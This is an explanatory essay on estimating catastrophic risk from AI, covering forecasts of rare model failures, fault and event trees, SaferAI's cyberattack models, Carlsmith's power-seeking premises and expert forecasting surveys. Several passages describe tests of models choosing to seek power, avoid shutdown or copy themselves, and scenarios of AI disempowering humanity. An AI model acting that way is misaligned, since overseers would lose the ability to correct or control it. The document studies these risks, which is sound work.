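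Scores that describe behaviour can be even easier to mistake for risks. When IMD explained why it moved its AI Safety Clock in March 2026, it cited a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London in which AI models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The result is disturbing, but it measures how models play a war game. The chance of AI using nuclear weapons in the real world would also depend on whether governments let AI make such decisions and how often nuclear crises occur. IMD lists this study alongside model releases, chip deals and drone production, but gives no rule for converting any of them into minutes on the clock, so two people with the same list could set it to different times and neither could show that the other was wrong.

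### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Developers also want to know how often a model will misbehave once millions of people use it. Counting failures in tests is impractical for very rare behaviour because of the rule of three. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, describes a way to learn more from each test.

Most tests record only whether a model's answer to a query was harmful. But a model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that gets a safe answer in a test might still get a harmful one in 1% of attempts. Jones and colleagues measure the probability of a harmful answer, *p*, for every test query, either by repeating the query or by calculating *p* from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. They then look at how the highest *p* grows as the number of queries increases.

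The method relies on a regularity in these highest values. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by roughly the same proportion. Take an invented case in which the riskiest of 100 queries has a *p* of 0.001% and the riskiest of 1,000 has 0.1%. The corresponding values of −ln p are 11.5 and 6.9, so each tenfold increase multiplies −ln p by 0.6. Continuing the pattern gives these forecasts:

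| Number of queries | −ln p of the riskiest query | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 11.5 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 8.3% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably have seen no failures, but could still forecast that someone among 100,000 users will find a query that causes a failure about one time in twelve. Jones and colleagues make such forecasts by fitting a straight line to the ten riskiest test queries, after converting each query's failure probability p to −ln(−ln p), a scale on which the pattern becomes linear.

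They first tested the method on requests for instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each substance, they had an AI model write 100,000 queries, made forecasts from small samples, and compared the forecasts with results from much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their main tests of the riskiest query, which used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they report that 72% were.

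Some of the forecasts were far off. In the main tests, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% figure covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. These large ratios mostly concern tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries had a larger average error, of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake for safety, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

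Jones and colleagues also tested whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They gave it multiple-choice questions under up to 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling it to act as a medical assistant. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error rose to 14 points for questions where no instructions in the small sample used for forecasting had made the bad choice more likely than not, the cases a developer most needs to forecast. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it would do as an agent with real tools.

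The longest of these extrapolations covered a factor of about 1,000, but popular models handle billions of queries. Jones and colleagues think the pattern would continue, but they haven't tested it at that scale, and they note that their forecasts tend to become too high as the extrapolation gets longer. It is also easy to fit a line through ten points slightly wrong, and a small error can change the forecast a lot. If −ln p in the invented case were multiplied by 0.7 each time instead of 0.6, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 1.9% instead of 8.3%.

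A more serious limitation is that the test queries must resemble those people will send later. An attacker who learns from each refusal doesn't draw queries at random from the developer's sample, and users keep finding new uses for a model. The developer must also know which behaviour to look for. If nobody had thought to test whether agents would attack another company, the developer would have had no values of *p* from which to forecast such an attack.

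Where these conditions hold, the method can replace a guess with a measurement, but only for one step toward a catastrophe. For example, a forecast that somebody will eventually get a model to give instructions for making a poison doesn't include the probability that this person wants to use them, can obtain the ingredients and manages to kill more than 1,000 people.

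## Building an estimate from scenarios

An analyst can cover all the steps between a dangerous ability and a catastrophe by writing out a scenario, a sequence of events leading from a cause to a harm, and estimating how likely each event is. Touzet and colleagues find that in most work on AI, researchers either describe scenarios without numbers or put numbers only on the steps that are easy to measure, even if other steps matter more.

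### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree traces a disaster back to its causes, while an event tree traces a first failure forward to its possible consequences. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) names the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of both.

Take a cyberattack that leaves a city without electricity for days. All the numbers for this example, here and later, are invented. A small fault tree for one year might look like this:

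- The city has a long blackout if BOTH of these happen:
  - An attacker takes control of the power grid through EITHER of these routes:
    - a stolen password (10%)
    - a flaw in the software (2%)
  - Engineers fail to restore power within a day (25%)

When either cause is enough, we find the chance that neither occurs and subtract it from 1. If the two routes are independent, the attacker's chance of taking control is 1 − 0.90 × 0.98, or 11.8%. When both events are necessary, we multiply the probabilities, so the yearly chance of a long blackout is 11.8% × 25%, or about 3%.

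The event tree begins when an attacker gets into the grid company's office network:

- Staff notice in time (70%): no harm
- Staff don't notice (30%)
  - The attacker can't reach the control system (80%): stolen data
  - The attacker reaches it (20%)
    - Engineers restore power within a day (75%): short blackout
    - Engineers fail to restore it (25%): long blackout

Multiplying the probabilities along the last branch gives 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.25, so 1.5% of intrusions end in a long blackout. Another 4.5% end in a short one, 24% in stolen data and 70% in no harm. An event tree suits a near miss, such as the attack on Hugging Face. For a catastrophe that nobody has seen, starting from the disaster and looking for causes is usually easier.

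### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks, published a method that combines such trees with expert judgement. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe its six steps, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply them to cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they calculate

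expected harm a year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

The first step is to choose scenarios, each of which combines a kind of attacker, a kind of target and a method. The lists that Murray and colleagues suggest allow 560 combinations. The cyber team chose nine, ranging from amateurs sending deceptive emails to the most capable states spying on governments. They included only scenarios where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so readers can't infer from these nine how often AI helps attackers in general.

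The second step is to split each scenario into factors. To estimate the chance of success, the team used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 aims that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network or moving between its computers. They included an aim as a step in the attack only if failing at it would stop the attack.

In step three, they estimated every factor for a world where attackers get no real help from AI, mostly using data from the previous two or three years. To test whether reviewers would catch bad estimates, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one expert, who disputed all three. But a good reviewer can't replace missing data. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and damage records are too incomplete to reveal a gradual increase caused by AI, according to GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*. (GovAI is a research organisation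 that studies AI governance.)

Step four is to choose indicators. The team considered more than 20 sets of test tasks and picked Cybench, which contains 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws. Neither tests how well a model deceives people, although some of the scenarios begin with deceptive emails.

Step five connects the indicators to the factors. The team asked nine cybersecurity experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. For a scenario in which criminals lock a small company's files and demand a ransom, each expert estimated ten factors at five difficulty levels, giving a range with each of the 50 estimates. SaferAI reports in its forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* that this scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, the team had the language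 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

Step six combines the estimates by simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws one value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. After many repetitions, the results show how likely each level of yearly harm is. Drawing all the values in each run from one expert preserves the correlations between them, since someone who expects many attackers may also expect each to do more damage.

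### What the cyber models found

Murray and colleagues compared attackers without AI to attackers with the best AI of October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. Expected harm was higher with AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and the largest relative increase was for amateurs sending deceptive emails. Expected harm rose further when the team assumed an AI that could solve every task in both tests. The comparison predates the attack on Hugging Face by nine months, so the results are weak evidence about the best AI now.

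In the other two scenarios, spying by states and ransom attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the harm. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI, which lowered the averages, so at least part of the apparent reduction comes from the shape of the model's ranges.

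The ransom attack on a small company is the only scenario that both groups estimated. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and always within 15%, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because the estimates are multiplied together, these gaps compound, and the human experts' increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'. Human experts also thought extreme outcomes more likely, so their average was higher than at least three-quarters of the results simulated from their estimates. If the human experts are right, the totals for the other eight scenarios are probably too low, but the team has not checked either group's estimates against real attacks.

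Some of the results depend less on the totals. The human experts estimated that attackers without AI had more trouble gaining higher access rights than moving between computers, and that the reverse was true for attackers with the AI of late 2025. A company deciding which defence to improve can use this comparison even if the estimated damage is badly wrong. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

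GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates, in dollars, a related danger from programs that spread between computers and destroy data. It splits the risk into attackers' ability, their willingness and the resulting damage. It concludes that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers find and exploit flaws as well as elite ones do, the extra damage would plausibly reach billions of dollars a year.

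GovAI also surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters in 2025. When they assumed this ability was widely available, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median for expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. These figures are conditional, so a government that wants a forecast also has to estimate the chance that the ability becomes widely available.

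### A blackout with and without AI

In the blackout example, suppose AI brings in new attackers, speeds up existing ones and makes some steps of an attack easier, but doesn't affect how fast engineers restore power.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 | 40 |
| Attacker gets into the office network | 10% | 15% |
| Staff don't notice | 30% | 40% |
| Attacker reaches the control system | 20% | 25% |
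| Engineers fail to restore power within a day | 25% | 25% |
| Expected long blackouts a year | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Deaths per long blackout | 400 | 500 |
| Expected deaths a year | 12 | 75 |

AI at most doubles any one factor, but the increases multiply, so expected deaths rise more than sixfold, an uplift of 63 deaths a year. The chance of at least one long blackout in a year rises from 3% to 14%.

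None of these inputs is exact. Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that each true value with AI lies between half and twice her estimate. Suppose also that each true value is equally likely to be above or below her estimate, and that the errors are independent. The next table adds one factor at a time.

| Quantity, with AI | Central estimate | 90% range | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 40 | 20–80 | 4 |
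| Intrusions a year | 6 | 2.3–16 | 7 |
| Unnoticed intrusions a year | 2.4 | 0.7–8 | 11 |
| Times attackers reach the control system | 0.6 | 0.15–2.4 | 16 |
| Long blackouts a year | 0.15 | 0.03–0.7 | 22 |
| Deaths a year | 75 | 14–410 | 30 |

With *n* factors, the range runs from the central estimate divided by 2^√n to the central estimate multiplied by 2^√n. Some factors will be too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel, and the range grows more slowly than it would if the analyst were wrong in the same direction about everything. In that case, doubling or halving all six factors would multiply or divide the result by 64, giving a range from about 1 death a year to 4,800.

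Even with independent errors, the simulated results average about 130 deaths, well above the central estimate of 75, because a few very high results raise the average. An analyst who publishes one number therefore has to say whether it is the average or the central estimate.

The sixfold increase may be more reliable than either total. If the analyst overestimated deaths per blackout by the same factor with and without AI, both totals are too high but their ratio is unchanged.

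### Carlsmith's six premises

SaferAI's formula uses the number of attempts per year, but there is no historical record of attempts without AI from which to estimate that number for an AI system escaping human control. In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a member of the team says they are taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe (extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's potential) by 2070. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as hacking or persuasion, and that can plan and understand what power would let them do. He listed six premises that together imply such a catastrophe and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier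 ones are true.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
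| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. Moderate changes to the individual probabilities can produce an increase of that size. For example, raising the two 40% figures to 57% is enough to double the product.

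His numbers are degrees of belief about one course of events, whereas SaferAI models attacks that happen many times a year, so it can start from past rates. He also considers only one route to catastrophe and leaves out deliberate misuse, so the total risk from AI should be higher than his figure.

### Stories with a frequency and a size

Carpenter and colleagues are more worried about routes that nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, they propose that one group write detailed stories of possible catastrophes, including what causes them and what might stop them. Insurance underwriters then estimate how often each kind of event would happen and how much it would cost, and decision-makers combine the results. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently, which seems wise because someone who has spent weeks making a story convincing may no longer be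 able to judge how likely it is.

The underlying model treats catastrophes as random events with random sizes. If events happen at an average rate of λ a year and each causes a loss *X*, the probability of at least one event with a loss above *x* in a year is

1 − e^(−λ × P(X > x))

We can apply this to the blackouts, which happen 0.15 times a year with AI and kill 500 people on average. The next table compares an exponential curve for the number of deaths with a power law that has the same average and an exponent of 1.5.

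| Yearly chance of a blackout that kills | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| more than 1,000 people | 2% | 1% |
| more than 10,000 people | 1 in 3 billion | 1 in 3,100 |

Both curves give 75 expected deaths a year, but the chance of a very large disaster is about a million times higher on one than on the other. SaferAI's method doesn't capture such differences, because experts estimate the average damage and their uncertainty about that average, not how much damage varies between attacks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this probably understates total damage when rare attacks cause most of it, and recommend modelling extreme cases separately.

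### Which way the errors push

Treating the steps in a scenario as independent makes the estimate too low when a shared cause, such as attacker skill, raises the chance of success at every step. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance of passing each of three steps, while the rest have a 10% chance at each. The average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. But the true chance of passing all three is 36.5%, because an attacker who passes one step is probably skilled and likely to pass the others.

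If the three steps are alternative routes, so that passing any one is enough, the averages overstate rather than understate the chance of success, giving 87.5% when the true figure is 63.5%. Multiplying can also overstate the risk when success at one step makes the next one harder, as when a break-in sets off an alarm.

Carlsmith's conditional probabilities avoid this problem if a reader applies them correctly. Someone estimating the probability of his fifth premise has to imagine a world where AI systems have already caused $1 trillion of damage despite people's efforts to stop them. In that world, AI is probably powerful and hard to control, so 40% may be reasonable even for someone who thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely. If that person entered their overall probability of a takeover instead, they would count the same doubts several times.

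SaferAI's experts likewise estimated each step on the assumption that the attacker had passed the one before. But Murray and colleagues' estimates are probably too low, because they didn't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, and easier attacks should attract more of them. Jackson and colleagues add that an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, and say that modelers rarely justify assuming independence. But dropping that assumption is laborious, because an expert would have to estimate how each pair of factors is related, and ten factors make 45 pairs.

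**Missing routes.** Leaving out a way for the disaster to happen makes the estimate too low. Engineers normally add a small probability for causes they haven't modelled, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. They also admit that they favoured attacks that have been common in the past. Experts had suggested new kinds of scenario, such as an AI agent as the attacker, but the team thought these would probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. The attack on Hugging Face seven months later was of this kind. None of the team's nine scenarios describes it, although its limited damage fits their view that such events add little risk.

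Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current estimates may in effect be lower bounds because they cover so few scenarios. That assumption is safe only if the estimates for the included scenarios aren't too high. SaferAI's estimates might be too high because Murray and colleagues assume that defences stay the same as AI improves and that attackers can get around every safeguard on the AI they use.

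Splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the final estimate, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Suppose each premise has a 95% chance of being true, but a cautious forecaster gives it 85%. With two premises, she gets 72% instead of 90%. With ten, she gets 20% instead of 60%. Murray and colleagues also note that experts who judge a whole step can allow for methods nobody has listed, while finer splitting forces them to consider only the listed ones.

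Listing many alternative routes to catastrophe can make an estimate too high. An analyst who lists 30 independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and gives each a 1% chance, because 0% seems too confident, gets a 26% chance that at least one occurs. High figures from long lists of dangers therefore deserve suspicion, as do low figures from long chains of premises.

One way to avoid these problems is to ask experts about the outcome directly. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* expects this to be more accurate than multiplying many small estimates, because the formula doesn't capture how attacks might increase once they become very profitable or how defenders would respond to heavy losses. The SaferAI team agreed about these effects but replied that a broad question relies even more on each expert's own picture of the world, and experts already interpret very narrow questions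 differently. Asking for both kinds of estimate seems better than choosing between them. If an expert's estimates for the steps multiply to 1% but she puts the whole event at 10%, she has either missed a route or misjudged a step, and can go back to find out which.

### From one scenario to total risk

Jackson and colleagues leave most of these problems unsolved in their September 2026 paper, which is based partly on a workshop with 22 experts. They found no agreement on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk. Most models show a single moment, so they don't capture how attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Adding detail can make a model look more accurate while making it depend on more guesses. They also know of no objective test for whether a set of scenarios is large enough, even for cyberattacks, where researchers have good catalogues of attack methods, and loss of control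 has no past cases from which to build a catalogue.

Estimates for single scenarios are hard to combine into a total risk, partly because adding them counts some harm twice when the scenarios overlap. One of SaferAI's nine scenarios covers criminals who steal passwords and sell them to other criminals. Most of the damage comes later, when the buyers use the passwords in ransom attacks, and some of those attacks could also appear in the ransom scenarios. Murray and colleagues suggest linking such models instead of treating them as separate.

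Harm outside the chosen scenarios is a bigger problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine scenarios with no overlap add up to $10 billion of expected damage a year. If they cover 80% of the risk, the total is $12.5 billion, and if they cover 20%, it is $50 billion. We can't work out the share they cover from the scenarios alone. Broader scenarios would cover more of the risk, but Murray and colleagues found that experts could give credible estimates only for quite detailed ones.

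Some decisions don't require the total. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions, and point out that two models can give very different estimates of yearly damage but rank safeguards in the same order. A government can use that ranking to choose which safeguard to pay for first, but not to decide whether the risk from AI is acceptable.

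## Asking experts and forecasters

When an expert gives a probability for a whole catastrophe, she may be combining base rates, incidents, capability tests and scenarios, and nobody else can see how she weighed them. Elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people, can ensure that everyone on a panel answers the same question and that readers learn how much the panel disagreed, but it can't make the experts' judgements correct.

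### How to run a panel

When data are scarce, researchers often use the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and revise, usually over several rounds. Anonymity limits the pressure to conform, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used the method with 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025.

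An organiser might want a panel to estimate the probability of the rewritten version of IMD's midnight, in which more than 1,000 people die because an AI system did something its operators had forbidden or tried to stop. The panel would need people who understand AI systems, people who understand what such a system could damage (power grids, for example), and people with a good forecasting record. If the organiser invites only people already known for their views on AI risk, the panel's estimate will reflect those views. A safer method is to draw names at random from a published list, such as everyone who presented a paper at a conference, and to record how many decline.

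Next, the organiser settles the wording and tests it. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts tests its survey questions by having trial respondents think aloud while they answer. If two of them understand "forbidden" differently, the organiser can still change the question.

Each panellist then writes down a probability and their reasons before seeing anyone else's. The briefing should leave out earlier estimates, because people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this effect, called anchoring, among the main limitations of expert surveys. The briefing on AI for the 2022 forecasting tournament included seven published estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. That makes it harder to treat the AI experts' median of 3% for extinction by AI as an independent judgement.

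When panellists exchange reasons, some disagreements turn out to be misunderstandings. In the imaginary panel, one person starts at 80% because she expects terrorists to make a virus with a chatbot's help. The definition excludes harm that people cause with an obedient chatbot, so she lowers her answer to 50%. Another gives 0.01% because he doubts that anyone will let AI control equipment that lives depend on. A grid engineer may be able to tell him whether that is already happening. If he still disagrees, the organiser should leave his answer alone, since people who agree because they are tired of arguing are no more likely to be right.

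After everyone has revised in private, the organiser combines the answers by a rule she chose before seeing them. Otherwise she could pick the rule that gives the figure she wants.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament followed much of this procedure. From June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters answered questions about AI, nuclear weapons, diseases and other dangers. They worked in teams over four stages, refining their own forecasts and written reasons. The organisers paid for persuasive reasons. They also paid for accurate predictions of what other participants would say, because nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100.

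| Median forecast by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts in the last row are AI experts, who thought extinction by AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI was 2.13%.

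Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The format may be partly to blame. In a comment on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled that a single forecast took about 90 minutes and that feedback often arrived more than a week later, after he had forgotten the details. His dozen teammates were mostly anonymous. Another participant complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions instead of concentrating on the main disagreements.

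But some of the disagreement probably had little to do with AI. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. This suggests that their estimates partly reflected a general view of how fragile civilisation is, which an argument about neural networks wouldn't change. Participants also disagreed about how fast AI would develop. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction by AI when the organisers told them to assume that AI would match or transform human work by 2070.

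Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with many members who worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. The forecasts are also old, since participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

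### What a newer panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP asked these groups about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Respondents answered separately for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

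| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would push governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

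These figures are conditional on a scenario. If we gave rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80%, both invented and ignoring anything in between, the probability by 2100 would be

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

Another LEAP question asked forecasters what share of panellists would say, in 2030, that AI most resembled the rapid scenario. The institute first published the result as a 23% probability of rapid progress. A forecaster who is certain that 23 panellists in 100 will choose that scenario answers 23%, and so does one who sees a 23% chance that all of them will and otherwise expects none to. Only the second forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance of winning the vote, so the result can't be read as the probability of rapid progress. The institute restored the original wording after criticism, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

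LEAP also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts think that if such an event happens, there is a one in four chance it happens by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives a rough estimate of 16% for such an event by 2031.

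The MIT panel was far more pessimistic. Its experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe by 2030, assuming business as usual. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Overlap between the risks would lower that figure. The two panels also defined catastrophe differently. IDM reports that the MIT panel counted civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy as well as deaths and financial losses. Even so, it is hard to believe both panels. LEAP's question seems the better guide to deaths and damage, because it describes one recognisable event instead of a long list of dangers.

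The MIT experts also estimated each risk with cost-effective safeguards in place. Their estimates fell for every risk but stayed above 10% for five, including weapons and cyberattacks.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. The surveys reach many researchers but allow no discussion, since each person answers alone, in about a quarter of an hour. The best-known question is about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The latest survey dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the main results.

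| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | about 20,000 | about 20,000 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median probability | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The median doubled but the mean rose by only two percentage points, probably because people prefer round numbers. When many people answer exactly 5% or exactly 10%, the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half the answers are at least 10%, even if only a few people in a hundred have changed their answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that in 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In the later survey, 51% did.

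Both averages hide wide disagreement. In 2023, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The newer answers were 21 months old when they were published, so they don't reflect how researchers reacted to the incidents of 2026.

### People who don't answer

When few people respond to a survey, their answers may differ greatly from those of the whole group invited. About 10% of the people invited in 2024 responded, and roughly half of the respondents put the risk at 10% or more. The share among everyone invited could therefore be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the nonrespondents agreed, to about 95%, if all of them did. To narrow that range, we need evidence about the people who didn't respond.

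A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI hadn't opened the 2023 survey. AI Impacts replied that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of people who answered at least one question finished the survey. It also checked respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines and found that their median was also 5%, so people already worried about AI can't have produced that figure.

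This check is less helpful for detecting people who refused because they find such surveys silly. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents may have stayed away because of their opinions. A pessimistic assumption is that they would all have answered 0%, while the other non-respondents would have answered like the people who took part. The median for everyone invited would then be roughly the 45th percentile of the actual answers, which AI Impacts says is still 5%. The mean would fall from 16.2% to 14.8%, a change that wouldn't matter much to a government.

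The surveys may also miss people who know the newest systems best. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the 2024 survey think it underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey.

Selection can have much larger effects when respondents chose to attend an event. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked nearly the same question at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer beforehand was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among AI researchers. Kestin and Soares also asked the attendees to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised their answers.

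After about an hour of talk and discussion, the median was in the 60–80% band. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Newcomers seem to change their estimates much more readily than the tournament's participants did, so an organiser should ask panellists what they already know and record what they read or hear before answering.

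### The same question in different words

Experts should give the same forecast whether they are asked for the probability of an event by a certain date or the date by which it reaches a certain probability. Grace and colleagues tested this on the arrival of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked a random half of respondents for the chance that this would be feasible within periods such as 10, 20 and 50 years, and the other half how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. In 2023, the first half's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second half's implied a 50% chance within 17 years. The published forecast, 2047, averages curves fitted to the answers from both halves, so it falls between the two dates.

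Changing "tasks" to "occupations" made an even bigger difference. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, the 50% date was 2116, which is 69 years later than the date for tasks. They don't know why the dates differ so much, since an occupation is presumably made up of tasks. The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 survey. Anyone who uses expert forecasts of AI's arrival as one step in a scenario can therefore get very different risk estimates from the same experts, depending on how the question was worded.

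It doesn't always matter whether a question gives a date and asks for a probability, or gives a probability and asks for a date. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the public when AI would have subjective experience, and found no significant difference between the two forms. But an organiser can't know beforehand whether the form will affect answers to a new question, so they should try both. They can then ask any panellist whose two answers conflict to reconcile them.

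Researchers' answers about extinction depend less on the wording of the question than their answers about dates do. AI Impacts asked about extinction in three ways in 2023, and the median answers were all 5% or 10%. The median was 5% both when the question covered only the next hundred years and when it had no time limit. Respondents may expect nearly all the danger to come within those hundred years, or they may have ignored the time limit. The public's answers seem to depend far more on how the question is asked. In a follow-up to the tournament, changing the question's format changed the public's median almost a millionfold.

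Simply asking about extinction may also affect the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how AI Impacts frames the extinction question. When another survey let more than 4,000 AI researchers name their main concern in their own words, only 3% mentioned existential risk, according to Portfolio. That result is compatible with a median extinction estimate of 5% or 10%, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud or unemployment. A government needs the probability, so it has to ask for it directly.

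### Three averages of the same five answers

Returning to the imaginary panel, suppose five people's final answers are 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean is their sum divided by five:

(0.01% + 0.1% + 1% + 10% + 50%) ÷ 5 = 12.2%

The median is the middle answer, 1%. For the geometric mean of odds, we convert each probability *p* to odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the five odds together and take the fifth root:

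(0.0001 × 0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.111 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0102

Dividing these odds by 1 plus the odds converts them back to a probability of 1.0%. The median and the geometric mean agree here only because the five answers are evenly spaced. The averages respond differently when one person's answer changes.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 12.2% | 1% | 1.0% |
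| 50% becomes 95% | 21.2% | 1% | 1.8% |
| 0.01% becomes 1 in 100 million | 12.2% | 1% | 0.16% |
| 1% becomes 5% | 13.0% | 5% | 1.4% |

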